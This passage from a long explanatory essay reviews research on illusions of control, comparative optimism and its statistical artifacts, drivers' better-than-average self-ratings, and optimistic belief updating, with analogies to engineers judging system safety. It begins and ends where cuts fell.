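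The test also had the limitation that Gino and colleagues later identified. Since the keys had no effect, every error was an overestimate. A trader who is bad at judging control in general would score high, but might underestimate the keys' effect in a version where they worked most of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that traders who misjudge this kind of task tend to be less successful, but weaker evidence that an exaggerated belief in their own influence is the reason.

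Later research on markets has mostly measured things other than judgments of control. *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence* (2021) found that investors expected to beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 13 percentage points on average. Those who remembered their past returns as better than they had been were more overconfident and traded more often. *Behavioural Effects and Market Dynamics in Field and Laboratory Experimental Asset Markets* (2020) found that the number of orders people placed in simulated markets was related to their earnings in the field version but not in the laboratory, where nearly all participants were novices.

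The trader study also provides little evidence on whether such traders are too sure of their estimates, a bias known as overprecision. In research outside the trading floor, Hilton and colleagues (2011) found that people's general sense of control did not correlate with overprecision. These later findings fit the broad idea that people in markets often overrate themselves. None of the later studies repeated the comparison between professional traders' illusions of control and their performance, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 2003 result.

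### Controlling most of a system

Someone who builds a complex system may have a lot of control over one hazard and little over another. Suppose an engineer's safety checks prevent 85% of the failures that faulty code would cause and 15% of those that customers would cause by misusing the system. If she errs in the same directions as the people clicking the mouse, she might believe that the checks prevent only 70% of the code failures and as many as 30% of the misuse failures.

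She will then expect ten failures a year, three from code and seven from misuse. The true average is also ten, but with 1.5 from code and 8.5 from misuse. She would look well calibrated to anyone who compared only her total with the records, even though she underestimates the hazard she controls least. This example assumes that errors in a short task with a mouse carry over to years of work, which none of these experiments tested.

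Both of her errors could do harm. In a blog post also called *Illusions of Control*, Moore warns that people who overestimate their control persist with actions that do nothing, while people who underestimate it give up on things they could change. The engineer might neglect other defences against misuse because she relies on her checks, or cut back on code review because she doesn't realise how much it prevents.

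In the laboratory, she could correct both errors by not pressing the button in half of the rounds. But she can rarely switch off the checks on a dangerous system to see what they do, so she may have to learn this from other people's systems, which differ from hers in ways she can't fully know.

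## Rating one's own risk below other people's, and the statistical objection

An engineer who can't test her own precautions can still say whether she thinks her system is safer than other people's. Psychologists have asked people to compare their own risks with other people's since the late 1970s, because the answers seem to reveal a bias even when nobody knows the true risks.

In 1980, Neil Weinstein published the study that started this research. Kruger and Burrus (2004) recount in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* that he asked 258 students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with the average student's. Some events were good, such as owning a home or living past 80, and others were bad, such as lung cancer or a heart attack before 40. On average, the students thought they were more likely than others to experience the good events and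 less likely to experience the bad ones.

Any one student might be right to rate their own risk below other people's, but if all the students judged themselves accurately, the ratings above average should cancel out those below it. They didn't, so Weinstein concluded that the students as a group were unrealistically optimistic. Researchers can use his method without medical records and without waiting to see who falls ill. By 1998 he could list more than 300 articles on the subject.

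The pattern is still easy to find. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, a study of nearly 8,700 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that participants rated their own risk of infection 0.80 standard deviations below average, a large effect. Psychologists now disagree more about what such answers mean than about whether people give them.

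### Accurate people who look optimistic

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, argued that unbiased people could produce Weinstein's results. Very bad events are usually rare, so most people's risk really is below average. In the same way, most people have more than the average number of legs, because a few people have one or none. Harris and Hahn described three statistical artifacts that this lopsidedness can produce in a survey. These patterns look like bias but come from the measuring scale, the sample or random error.

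Scale attenuation occurs when the scale is too short for the people at high risk. Researchers typically offer answers from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris and colleagues use the example of lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get, and imagine that everyone knows their own future. The 6% who will get the disease circle +3. The other 94% know that they won't, and might circle −1. The average is:

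0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would take an average of −0.76 as evidence of optimism, even though nobody has made a mistake. Because everyone else circles −1, the future patients would have to circle nearly 16 to bring the average to zero, but the scale stops at 3.

A wider scale helps only a little. McGraw Hill's *Additional Resources for Chapter 1*, a set of textbook exercises, includes a version of the survey with answers from "100% less (no chance)" to "5 times average", but someone certain to get lung cancer has nearly 17 times the average risk. If the future patients chose the highest answer and everyone else the lowest, the class would appear to put its own risk at 30% of the average. A 1996 study by Otten and van der Pligt, cited by Harris and colleagues, provides some direct evidence that the scale matters. It found more comparative optimism on a scale from −4 to +4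 than on one from −100 to +100.

Minority undersampling means a survey is more likely to include too few of the people who will experience an event than too many. In a random sample of 100, the chance of getting fewer than six future lung cancer patients is 44%, and the chance of getting more than six is 39%. With five future patients, the average rating falls to 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.80. The problem is much worse for rarer events. If an event will happen to one person in 1,000, about 90% of 100-person samples will include none of the people affected, so everyone in those samples can correctly answer "less likely than average".

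The other 10% of samples, however, will include too many unlucky people. On an unlimited scale, the opposite errors would cancel out over many studies. Undersampling can therefore mislead a typical study, but it can't by itself explain why the average across all studies would lean towards optimism.

Base rate regression comes from random error in people's estimates of how common an event is. If the true figure is 6%, an estimate can be at most six points too low but up to 94 points too high, so the estimates will tend to average more than 6%. People who overestimate how common the event is will also overestimate their own risk, but by less.

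Suppose 60 people in 1,000 will get a disease, but everyone believes that 120 will. Each person also knows whether they have a warning sign, such as a family history, which 80% of future patients and 20% of other people have. Everyone starts from 12% and correctly applies Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence). The 236 people with the sign each conclude that their own risk is 35%, and the other 764 conclude that theirs is 3.3%. These estimates average 10.8%. The group is therefore too pessimistic about its own risk, which is really 6%, but still rates it below the 12% it assigns to the average person. The gap arises because 272 people would have the sign if 12% were going to get the disease, and only 236 have it.

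Moore and Healy explain similar patterns by arguing that people's guesses about others shift further than their guesses about themselves. Here, everyone reasons correctly from the same mistaken figure.

All three artifacts occur only if people know something about their own risk. If nobody did, everyone should circle zero. Non-smokers, for example, know something about their own risk of lung cancer. Such knowledge is one reason apparent optimism could be greater for events people can control, even without any bias.

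### Good events that rarely happen

Each of these artifacts lowers people's ratings for rare events, whether the events are good or bad. A rating below zero looks like optimism if the event is a disease but pessimism if it is a lottery win. A real optimist should expect to do better than average on both. Weinstein's list made these explanations hard to tell apart, because most of his good events were fairly common and most of his bad ones were rare.

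Harris and colleagues therefore repeated the study with rarer good events. They asked 102 female students at Cardiff University to compare themselves with the average female student in their year on 40 events, using a scale from −5 to +5. The students also estimated how many out of 100 of their peers would experience each event. These are some of their average answers:

| Event | Estimated number out of 100 | Own chance compared with average |
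|---|---|---|
| Own a home | 72 | +1.28 |
| Starting salary above £20,000 | 53 | +0.40 |
| Starting salary above £30,000 | 26 | −0.84 |
| Starting salary above £40,000 | 13 | −1.38 |
| Break a bone | 48 | +0.38 |
| Suffer an injury in a road accident | 27 | +0.41 |
| Get lung cancer | 13 | −1.21 |
| Contract AIDS | 3 | −1.75 |
| Divorce within five years of marrying | 33 | −1.25 |

Wishful thinking doesn't easily explain the salary ratings. If students believed what they wanted to believe, they should have been at least as hopeful about earning £40,000 as about earning £20,000. The average rating across all the bad events was −0.32, the usual sign of optimism, but the average across all the good events was −0.46, which by the same logic is pessimism. In a follow-up, 84 students rated seven common bad events and thought themselves more likely than average to experience them.

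The estimated frequency of an event accounted for 58% of the variation in ratings from one event to another. How much control the students thought people had over the event accounted for another 6%, and how much they wanted it to happen added nothing detectable. Desirability could still have a small effect, since the margin of error allows for a rise of about 0.1 points per standard deviation, compared with 0.56 for frequency. Chambers, Windschitl and Suls had earlier found an effect of desirability, but they took the desirability ratings and the comparisons from different groups of people.

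Divorce doesn't fit the pattern well. The students thought a third of their peers would divorce within five years, and that about as many would get some kind of cancer. Yet they rated themselves slightly more likely than average to get cancer and much less likely to divorce. They may have been optimistic about marriage, or believed that people have more control over divorce than over cancer.

### Hospital beds and five-pound notes

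Harris and colleagues then ran four experiments in which everyone received the same information about a risk, so rarity and private knowledge could not distort the comparison. In the first, 95 students saw a grid of black and white squares that represented hospital beds, with the black ones infected with an often fatal virus. Some students estimated their own chance of getting an infected bed, and the others estimated the chance for Sarah, another student at their university. Optimism should have lowered the students' estimates for themselves, but these were slightly higher than the estimates for Sarah, and the difference was not significant. The data were 6 to 11 times as probable if there was no difference as if people were optimistic, depending on how many squares were black.

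In the next experiment, 389 Americans considered two imaginary scenarios. In one, either they or a student called Alex would lose $100 if at least two of four dice throws came up six. In the other, a falling container might poison the drinking water of their own city or of a city in Europe. Again, who would suffer made no significant difference to people's estimates. However, people thought a harmful outcome was more likely than a harmless one with the same odds, so the scenarios were engaging enough to influence their estimates, but toward pessimism.

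The last two experiments used real money. At University College London, people heard about a game in which a player draws a counter four times from a bag of six, putting it back each time. One counter is red, and a player who draws it at least once loses £5. Among 200 people, the average estimate of the chance of drawing red was 46% with money at stake and 37% without. Both were below the true figure of 52%, but hope is unlikely to be the reason, because people were further off when there was nothing to lose. Whether they would play the game themselves made no difference to their estimates.

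Many of the players tried to return the £5 even after winning it, which suggests they hadn't believed it was theirs. The team repeated the game with the note hidden in an envelope, along with a form stating that the money belonged to the player. This time people with money at stake thought they were more likely to lose than another player was, but the effect of having something at stake did not replicate.

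These experiments are good evidence that people don't lower a probability just because the bad outcome would happen to them. They are weaker evidence about how people judge risks in ordinary life, where the risks aren't laid out in a grid of hospital beds. A person who wants to feel safe can look for reassuring facts and avoid worrying ones, and Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not test this. Dice and counters also give a player no control, so if optimism depends on feeling in control, as McKenna's results suggest, it should be weak or absent in these games.

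### Thinking mainly about oneself

Kruger and Burrus had already offered another explanation, egocentrism. When people compare their chances with the average person's, they think mostly about their own chances and too little about the other person's. Hardly anyone expects to own an island, so people rate their chances of owning one as below average, overlooking that it is just as unlikely for everyone else. Most Americans expect to own a home at some point, so they rate their chances of that as above average.

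Egocentrism and the statistical artifacts predict nearly the same answers, but egocentrism is a real mistake. Suppose that nobody in a group knows anything that distinguishes their own risk from the average. If Harris and Hahn's artifacts are the whole explanation, everyone will circle zero, meaning average risk, whereas egocentric people will still rate themselves below average for a rare event.

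Kruger and Burrus asked 50 students at the University of Illinois about 28 events. For 27 of them, the students rated themselves more likely than average to experience the event if it was common and less likely if it was rare, and 22 of these differences were statistically significant. The evidence for pessimism about common bad events was weaker, since only two of the seven differences were significant. An event's desirability also affected the ratings, but much less than its rarity did.

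In a second study they asked students to compare themselves with the median student, whom they described as more likely than about half of students to experience the event and less likely than the other half. Most people can't be below the median risk, although they can be below the average. The students still made the same kind of error. For all 36 events, more of them placed themselves on the side of the median that egocentrism predicts than on the other side, significantly so for 29. Artifacts that depend on the difference between an average and a typical person can't easily explain this result, assuming the students understood the description and didn't just picture an average person.

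Kruger and Burrus also found that students' comparisons depended much more on their estimates of their own chances than on their estimates of other people's. Harris and colleagues object that the same pattern would appear if people divided one estimate by the other, giving both their proper weight. They add that some apparent egocentrism is rational. People who take precautions against an avoidable disease have good reason to put their own risk below average, because not everyone will take them. But they cite experiments on two-person contests in which people were more egocentric than accuracy required.

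If people neglect others when making a comparison, asking them to estimate their own chances and other people's separately should reduce the error. When Kruger and Burrus subtracted their students' estimates for the average person from their estimates for themselves, the pessimism disappeared. The students rated their own prospects as better than the average person's for every kind of event, including rare good ones, for which the artifacts predict pessimism. Kruger and Burrus attribute the remaining optimism to motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they would like to be true. Among studies that compare oneself with others, this is probably the best evidence of a real bias, although the students answered on a seven-point scale and may have treated it as another comparison.

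The pandemic study *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* also used separate ratings. About 350 people rated their own risk of catching COVID-19 an average of 0.36 standard deviations below a peer's. Separate ratings avoid the short comparison scale, but they don't prevent base rate regression, which could produce a gap in the same direction.

### Checking expectations against income

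Weinstein, James Shepperd, William Klein and Erika Waters replied in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013) that the objection applies mainly to comparative optimism in groups, and that even there it is much less serious than it might seem. Harris and colleagues accept that their argument about scales applies only to that kind of optimism, but point out that most of the research is about it.

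Absolute optimism is easier to defend against the objection, because a researcher can compare what each person expected with what happened to them. Dawson (2023), in *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life*, did this for 36,312 people in a survey of British households that ran from 2009 to 2021. Each year, respondents said whether they expected to be better off financially in a year's time, worse off or about the same. Dawson compared their answers with the change in their household income, adjusted for inflation and household size, and counted any change of less than 5% as "about the same".

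Of some 247,000 predictions people made about their income, 35.0% were too optimistic, 33.8% were too pessimistic and 31.2% were correct. The difference between optimistic and pessimistic errors is only 1.2 percentage points, though it is statistically significant, as even a tiny difference would be in a sample of that size. People did not do much better than chance, since about 29% of predictions would have been correct even if expectations had been unrelated to what happened.

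The optimists were not clearly worse at forecasting than the pessimists. Of the people who expected to be better off, 35% saw their income fall by more than 5%, while 38% of those who expected to be worse off saw it rise by more than 5%. Optimistic errors were more common overall largely because more people predicted a gain than a loss.

The size of the tilt in either direction is uncertain. Someone who has just paid off a loan may rightly expect to be better off on the same income, and an unforeseeable recession would make reasonable expectations look optimistic. But no rating scale or minority missing from the sample can explain the result, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are strongly optimistic about everything that matters to them.

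Dawson found that people with the highest scores on tests of memory, verbal fluency and reasoning were about 35% less likely to be too optimistic than people with the lowest scores. The high scorers were also more likely to be too pessimistic. The finding is a correlation and concerns household finances, but engineers probably score well on such tests, so research on the general public could exaggerate how optimistic engineers are.

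Weinstein's observation that people rate themselves less likely than others to suffer rare misfortunes has held up for more than forty years, but his conclusion that optimism is the cause has held up less well. Some of the effect is probably a statistical artifact and some is probably egocentrism, neither of which involves wishful thinking. There may also be a real optimistic bias, but these studies give little reason to think it is large or applies to every kind of event.

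### Why rare catastrophes are the hardest case

Suppose a hundred firms run similar systems. One careless firm has a 10% chance of a catastrophe each year, and each of the others has a 0.1% chance. The average is about 0.2%, so 99 of the firms can truthfully say they are safer than average. The careless firm has 50 times the average risk, which is far beyond the top of any ordinary rating scale, and a survey of 20 random firms would miss it four times out of five. The industry would therefore look extremely optimistic even if every firm judged its own risk perfectly.

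Dawson's method would not help much here, because in about four years out of five none of the hundred firms would have a catastrophe, and there would be no outcome to compare with anyone's estimate. Researchers studying household income can look at what happened instead of relying on people's comparisons of themselves with others, but those comparisons are often the only data available for rare catastrophes, where they are least trustworthy.

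None of this shows that firms judge their own risks correctly. A researcher could get better evidence by surveying every leading firm in an industry, so that the sample can't miss the dangerous one, and by asking each firm to rank them all by safety instead of comparing itself with an average. If five firms each ranked themselves the safest, at least four would be wrong, however rare the catastrophe.

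## How belief in control lowers a person's estimate of their own risk: the case of drivers

Harris and colleagues found no optimism among players of games with dice and counters, who could not change the result. Drivers can reduce their risk by slowing down, leaving a longer gap or staying at home when it snows. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how drivers judge their own skill and safety, and much of that research concerns the effect of feeling in control.

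The usual explanation is that drivers believe they can influence whether they crash, expect to drive carefully, and conclude that they are less likely to crash than other people. This conclusion also depends on an unstated belief that other people will be less careful. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd suggest in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?* that this belief is why people are more optimistic about events they can control. They cite research in which people preferred a risk they could control to a smaller one they couldn't, because they thought they were better than others at preventing harm.

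### How control changes the estimate

Klein and Helweg-Larsen analyzed 27 samples and found that perceived control was linked to comparative optimism. The strength of the link depended on the participants' risk status. An earlier version of their analysis, which covered 21 studies, put the average correlation at 0.49, which would mean that perceived control accounts for about a quarter of the variation in people's optimism. The figure may not hold for drivers or engineers, since the link was stronger in some groups than in others.

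If this reasoning is right, feeling in control should lower people's estimates of their own risk more than their estimates of other people's. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd could check this in only a few studies, because most researchers ask people only to compare their risk with the average person's. In three groups that rated their own and other people's risk of HIV separately, people who felt more in control rated their own risk lower, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.28. In two of the groups, feeling in control was less strongly correlated with estimates of other people's risk. Among 147 gay men, though, the two correlations were equally strong. Those who felt in control may have thought that anybody could avoid infection, which is a belief more about the event than about themselves.

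Correlations can't establish that the feeling of control comes before the optimism, so other researchers compared situations that offer different amounts of control. DeJoy (1989), in *The Optimism Bias and Traffic Accident Risk Perception*, asked college-age drivers to compare their risk of various accidents with that of their peers. The drivers were more optimistic about accidents they considered more controllable. McKenna (1993) similarly compared accidents a driver can do little about, such as a burst tyre, with more controllable ones, such as losing control on a sharp bend.

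Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd object that such accidents also differ in severity and in how common they are. Rarity probably doesn't explain McKenna's result, because people tend to show more apparent optimism about rare events, and crashes from burst tyres are presumably the rarer kind. In a cleaner test, McKenna asked people about their chances of an accident as a driver and as a passenger. They felt safer than average only as drivers, which general optimism can't explain. Doğan (2006), in *Illusion of Control, Optimism Bias and Their Relationship to Risk-Taking Behaviors*, later found a gap between driver and passenger estimates among 307 Turkish drivers.

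Greening and Chandler varied both control and the base rate in *Why It Can't Happen to Me* (1997), an experiment with 330 students. They concluded that people take the base rate into account but underestimate their own risk because they overestimate their skill. Perceived control may also determine whether people think they are better or worse off than others, according to four studies by Menon, Kyung and Agrawal (2009).

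### When a lower estimate is correct

A non-smoker who rates her risk of lung cancer as below average is right, because she controls whether she smokes and chooses not to. Likewise, a careful driver should feel safer driving than riding with a randomly chosen driver. McKenna's comparison therefore shows that people's optimism depends on control, but not how much of that optimism is mistaken.

Suppose that keeping a long gap behind the car ahead cuts a driver's yearly crash risk from 4% to 2%, and that half of all drivers do it. The average risk is 3%, so a driver who always keeps the gap is right to think her risk is below average, at 2%. If she keeps it on only half of her trips, her risk is 3%, which is average. If the gap actually cuts the risk only to 3.5% and she still believes hers is 2%, she overrates her control. If the gap does halve the risk but nine in ten drivers keep it, the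 average is 2.2%, so her risk is only slightly lower, although her control over it has not changed.

Each of these mistakes takes different evidence to detect. A camera in her car could record how often she keeps the gap. A researcher could estimate how much the gap helps by comparing the crash records of similar drivers who do and don't keep it, and find out how common it is by observing traffic. A survey in which she only compares herself with the average driver can't distinguish between the three mistakes.

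Smokers are a simpler case. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd note that a smoker is plainly too optimistic if he thinks he is at less risk than non-smokers, but he may be right that he is at less risk than other smokers, because he may smoke less than they do.

Drivers' estimates of their own risk also depend on whom they compare themselves with. Holland and Rabbitt (1993), in *Self-bias in older drivers' judgments of accident likelihood*, questioned 80 people aged 50 to 79 about accidents when they were in control and when someone else was. People in their fifties thought they were considerably safer drivers than a mixture of people in their thirties, fifties and seventies, but no safer than others in their fifties. Part of the apparent bias may therefore have been a reasonable belief about age groups. Control still mattered when people compared themselves with their own age group. The only independent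 predictor of feeling safer was a general belief that one's own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens.

### Nine in ten above the median

The reasoning depends on drivers believing that they drive better than other people, and surveys find that most drivers believe this. Svenson (1981), in *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, asked 161 people in the United States and Sweden to rank themselves against the other participants, in bands from the bottom 10% to the top 10%. Each person rated either their safety or their skill, and each reported percentage is based on only about 40 people.

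In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) repeated the study online with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with drivers in their own state. Some used bands like Svenson's, and others used a scale that added the option "50% (average)".

| | Safer than the median driver | More skilled than the median driver |
|---|---|---|
| Svenson, United States | 88% | 93% |
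| Svenson, Sweden | 77% | 69% |
| Koppel and colleagues, Svenson's bands | 93% | 91% |
| Koppel and colleagues, with an "average" option | 91% | 78% |

Svenson's bands had no middle option, so people who felt average had to place themselves in the top or bottom half. When people had a middle option, 15% chose it for their skill, which explains most of the drop from 91% to 78%. Only 6% chose it for their safety, and 3% put themselves in the bottom half. Online volunteers might drive somewhat better than their state's drivers as a whole, but hardly enough to put nine in ten of them in the top half.

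People overrate themselves relative to others in much the same way on many other qualities. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 291 independent samples with more than 950,000 participants. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above their peers (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.84). If the differences follow a bell curve, about 78% of people rate themselves above the average peer. Zell and colleagues left out unpublished studies but saw little sign of publication bias. They also argue that people are not just boasting, citing other research in which people bet money on outranking others and paying them for accuracy did not remove the effect.

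### How most drivers could be right

Drivers may judge their own safety by different standards, such as accidents per kilometre or accidents per year. Elvik (2013), in *Er det mulig at flertallet av førere er sikrere enn gjennomsnittsføreren?* (Norwegian for "Is it possible that most drivers are safer than the average driver?"), cites figures for drivers aged 26 to 40. Those who drove about 1,300 kilometres a year had 72 accidents per million kilometres, while those who drove about 25,500 had 6. But the first group averaged 0.09 accidents per driver per year, and the second 0.15. Drivers in either group can therefore truthfully claim to be in the safer one, depending on which measure they use.

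The word "skilled" is just as open to interpretation. One driver may pride himself on handling a car well at speed, and another on driving cautiously enough not to need that ability. Lajunen, Sullman and Gaygısız (2022), in *Self-Assessed Driving Skills and Risky Driver Behaviour Among Young Drivers*, measured these two kinds of skill separately in a survey of 1,058 young Finns. If people judge themselves by the kind they are good at, most can rate themselves above average without misjudging their own driving. Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated themselves more favourably on vague qualities than on precise ones, as this explanation predicts.

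The other possibility is that most drivers really are safer than average, because a few risky drivers raise the average. Suppose that 80 of 100 drivers each have a 2% chance of a crash this year, and the other 20 each have a 17% chance. The average risk is 5%, so 80% of the drivers are safer than average. But the median driver, the one in the middle of the ranking, also has a 2% risk, so none of the 80 is safer than the median.

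Elvik shows that real crashes are unevenly distributed among drivers. In one of his data sets, from Connecticut in the 1930s, most drivers had no crash in three years, and those who had at least one had more than their share of crashes in the next three.

| Crashes in 1931–33 | Number of drivers | Average crashes per driver in 1934–36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26,259 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2,874 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 357 | 0.30 |
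| 3 | 31 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.70 |
| All drivers | 29,531 | 0.11 |

The 89% of drivers who had no crash in the first period were also safer than average in the second, though only by about 11%. Across 11 data sets, Elvik estimates that between 60% and 90% of drivers are safer than the average driver.

The higher figures are probably overestimates. A driver with no crash in three years may be a dangerous driver who was lucky, and Elvik's method gives everyone with the same record the same expected risk. If the drivers' true risks follow a gamma distribution, the lopsided curve statisticians usually assume for such data, only about 64% of the Connecticut drivers were safer than average. That is still a majority, so Elvik is right that "most drivers think they are safer than average" doesn't prove anyone is wrong. But Svenson asked people where they ranked, and no more than half of any group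 can be in its top half. Lopsided risks explain those answers only if people ignored the question and compared themselves with an average driver instead.

The egocentrism that Kruger and Burrus described is harder to rule out. Zell and colleagues report that people rate themselves below average at difficult skills such as juggling, but most drivers can drive competently. A driver who thinks "I'm good at this", and forgets that nearly everyone else is too, will put herself near the top. That may be why drivers rate themselves so highly. On a seven-point scale, Koppel's participants rated themselves 1.2 standard deviations above the midpoint for skill and 1.4 for safety, well above the average of 0.78 in the meta-analysis.

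### Whether confident drivers crash more

In 1965 Preston and Harris compared 50 drivers who had been hospitalized after crashes with 50 similar drivers who had clean records. The two groups rated their own driving about equally highly, although the police had blamed most of the first group for their crashes. The Connecticut figures suggest that the ratings should have differed, since drivers with one crash on record later had twice as many crashes as drivers with none.

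This result shows that bad drivers can think well of themselves, but not that doing so causes crashes. Doğan's survey of Turkish drivers comes closer to showing that. Drivers with more illusion of control reported more accidents, especially active ones, in which the driver hits something instead of being hit. Drivers who were more optimistic about their risk reported more traffic violations. *Is safety in the eye of the beholder?*, a review of road safety research, also treats overconfidence as a risk factor for crashes.

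Doğan measured both beliefs and accidents by questionnaire. Drivers who want to look good may rate themselves highly and leave out some crashes, which would hide a real link. Drivers who enjoy risk may report both their beliefs and their crashes frankly, which would exaggerate the link. Mileage could also make confident drivers crash more often, even if confidence had no effect on how they drive, because people who drive a lot tend to be more confident and to have more crashes each year.

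Official records avoid the first problem, though they miss many minor crashes. At least one study of older drivers had compared self-ratings with crash data on the same people, although Elvik complains that none of the surveys in which most drivers called themselves safer than average had collected such data. In *Confidence in, and self-rating of, driving ability among older drivers* (1998), researchers interviewed 125 drivers aged 77 and over in New Haven, Connecticut, and obtained about six years of their crashes, traffic violations and police stops. All of them rated themselves at least average for their age, and most rated themselves better. Their ratings were unrelated to their records. The ratings also did not match how well 35 of them drove in a road test, but with so few people, only a correlation above about 0.33 would have been statistically significant.

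These drivers may still have known something about their own ability, because experts who watch people drive don't predict crashes much better. Hoggarth (2013) followed older drivers without cognitive impairment for two years after a pass-or-fail on-road assessment and found no significant relationship between the result and later crashes. Those who drove more kilometres were more likely to crash or commit a traffic offence.

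Crashes depend heavily on luck, which limits how well anything can predict them. In the Connecticut data, differences in drivers' underlying risk account for only about 13% of the variation in how many crashes they had over three years. Even if drivers knew their own risk perfectly, their estimates would correlate with their crashes at only about 0.36. Real drivers know far less, so a study of 125 people could easily miss a real but modest link between the two.

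A better test would measure something that happens more often than crashes. A recorder in the car can log speed, hard braking and the distance to the car in front on every trip, without relying on the driver's memory or honesty. Researchers could then compare drivers who cover similar distances on similar roads to see whether those who rate themselves highest take more risks.

### What a clean record teaches

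Crashes depend partly on luck, which makes it hard for drivers, as well as researchers, to judge how safe a driver is. If an average driver has a 4% chance of a crash each year and a dangerous one has an 8% chance, their chances of getting through ten years without a crash are 66% and 43%. Someone who starts out thinking she is equally likely to be average or dangerous should, after ten years without a crash, still put the chance that she is dangerous at about 40%. Few people would feel that unsure after a decade without a crash.

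Drivers seem to grow more confident with experience. DeJoy found more optimism among students who had driven for longer, and Doğan found that young and novice drivers judged their risk more realistically. In the replication of Svenson's study, ratings of safety and skill rose with age and experience. Some of this confidence is justified, because people improve with practice. Holland and Rabbitt's older drivers all had decades of experience, and the number of years made no difference among them. However, those who currently drove more felt safer compared with others.

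Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd reviewed five studies of events such as earthquakes and sexually transmitted infections, and in four of them people who had experienced the event were less optimistic about it. The reviewers suggest that the experience may weaken people's sense of control or make the event easier to imagine. Preston and Harris's patients had recently been in a serious crash, yet they rated their driving as highly as other drivers rated theirs. The two findings are compatible, because a driver who blames the ice or the other car can expect more crashes without thinking less of his skill.

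People also make more cautious predictions when they are about to find out whether they were right. In one study that Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe, students predicted their exam scores three weeks before the exam and again a few minutes before it. They lowered their predictions for themselves but not for the average student. Drivers never face such a moment, because they start each trip expecting to arrive safely and nearly always do.

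Near misses are much more common than crashes, but they are ambiguous. A driver who brakes just in time can take it as a warning that she was following too closely or as proof of her quick reactions. Other people's opinions may be harder to explain away. Ross, Dodson and colleagues (2012), in *Self-rated Driving and Driving Safety in Older Adults*, studied how older Americans rate their own driving, since many states let them decide when to stop. Ross said in a University of Alabama at Birmingham press release that the biggest influence on these ratings was someone else suggesting that the driver cut down or stop driving.

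## Why base rates and warnings often leave personal estimates unchanged

A driver can know how often people crash and still expect to be safe. Greening and Chandler's participants took the base rate into account but overrated their own skill. Some inventors continue after experts tell them their invention will probably fail. *Resistance of Personal Risk Perceptions to Debiasing Interventions* (Weinstein and Klein, 2002) describes mixed results from giving people the facts about their risk. In a few studies, people took more precautions after learning how susceptible they were to a health problem. In others, the information did not change how people saw their risk, or changed it too little to affect what they did.

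### Four attempts to reduce optimism

In studies first published in 1995, Weinstein and Klein tried four ways to reduce people's optimism about their own risks, and none worked. They gave people lists of risk factors to draw attention to what put them in danger. They also tried to make people see themselves as worse off than others on such factors, since most people assume they are better off. In the remaining studies, people thought about individuals at high risk or named attributes that put someone at risk, which might be expected to make the danger feel closer.

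*Optimistic bias and food* (Miles and Scaife, 2003) reports that people who saw a list of risk factors became more optimistic about their own risk if they learned nothing about how other people stood on those factors. If a list for heart disease includes smoking and a poor diet, a reader who doesn't smoke gains a reason to feel safe and may forget that most other people don't smoke either. She can also decide that her diet isn't really poor. Thinking about a high-risk person, such as a chain-smoker, could also increase optimism, because nearly anyone would seem safe by comparison.

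Reviewing one's own behavior can have the same effect. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe a study in which some female Marines listed every time they had had sex and what contraception they had used. These women then estimated their own risk of an unplanned pregnancy as lower than Marines who made no list did, and lower than the actual pregnancy rate among similar Marines. The researchers think these women paid attention mainly to the precautions they had taken. An engineer who lists her safeguards before estimating her system's risk might make the same mistake.

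Weinstein had more success in the early 1980s, when he told students where other students stood on a list of risk factors. Students also became less optimistic when he and a colleague asked them to take the other person's perspective. But in both studies, students only compared their risk with other people's, so they may have lowered their estimates of other people's risk without raising their own. When researchers replace "the average person" with a close friend, the gap between the two estimates also shrinks, but in three of the four studies that Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd could check, only the estimates for the other person differed. Similarly, an engineer who learns that her rivals are careful may stop feeling superior without becoming more worried about her own system.

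### One piece of good news and one of bad

In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues reported experiments using a task that measures how people revise estimates of their own risk. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) describes the task. Participants estimate their chance of experiencing each of 80 unpleasant events, such as robbery, during their lifetime. The experimenters show them how common each event is in their population, and later ask for a second estimate. The news is good if the base rate is lower than the first estimate and bad if it is higher. The "update" is how many percentage points the person's estimate moves towards the base rate.

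Here is an invented example of each kind of trial:

| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate of own risk | 40% | 20% |
| Base rate shown | 30% | 30% |
| Second estimate of own risk | 32% | 23% |
| Update | 8 points | 3 points |

Suppose someone estimates their risk of two harms, and each estimate is ten points from the base rate. After learning the base rates, they lower the estimate that was too high by eight points but raise the one that was too low by only three. Sharot's team found that people on average adjust their estimates more after good news than after bad, and argued that this asymmetry keeps them optimistic. Someone who responded this way to equal amounts of good and bad news would come to expect less and less harm.

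In real data, the first estimates are rarely equally far from the base rate, so the team usually calculates, separately for good and bad news, how strongly each person's updates depend on the size of the initial error, and compares the two results.

### How a rational person can look optimistic

In 2016 Punit Shah and colleagues argued that this method can find an asymmetry in people who have no bias. The base rate describes the average person, but the task compares it with participants' estimates of their own risk. Garrett and Sharot illustrate the problem with someone who puts his own risk of robbery at 10% and the average person's at 40%, and then learns that the average is 30%. This means robbery is rarer than he thought, so by Bayes' theorem he should lower his own estimate to about 7%. But the task classes the 30% as bad news because it is higher than his 10%, so it would count the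 lower estimate as a move in the wrong direction.

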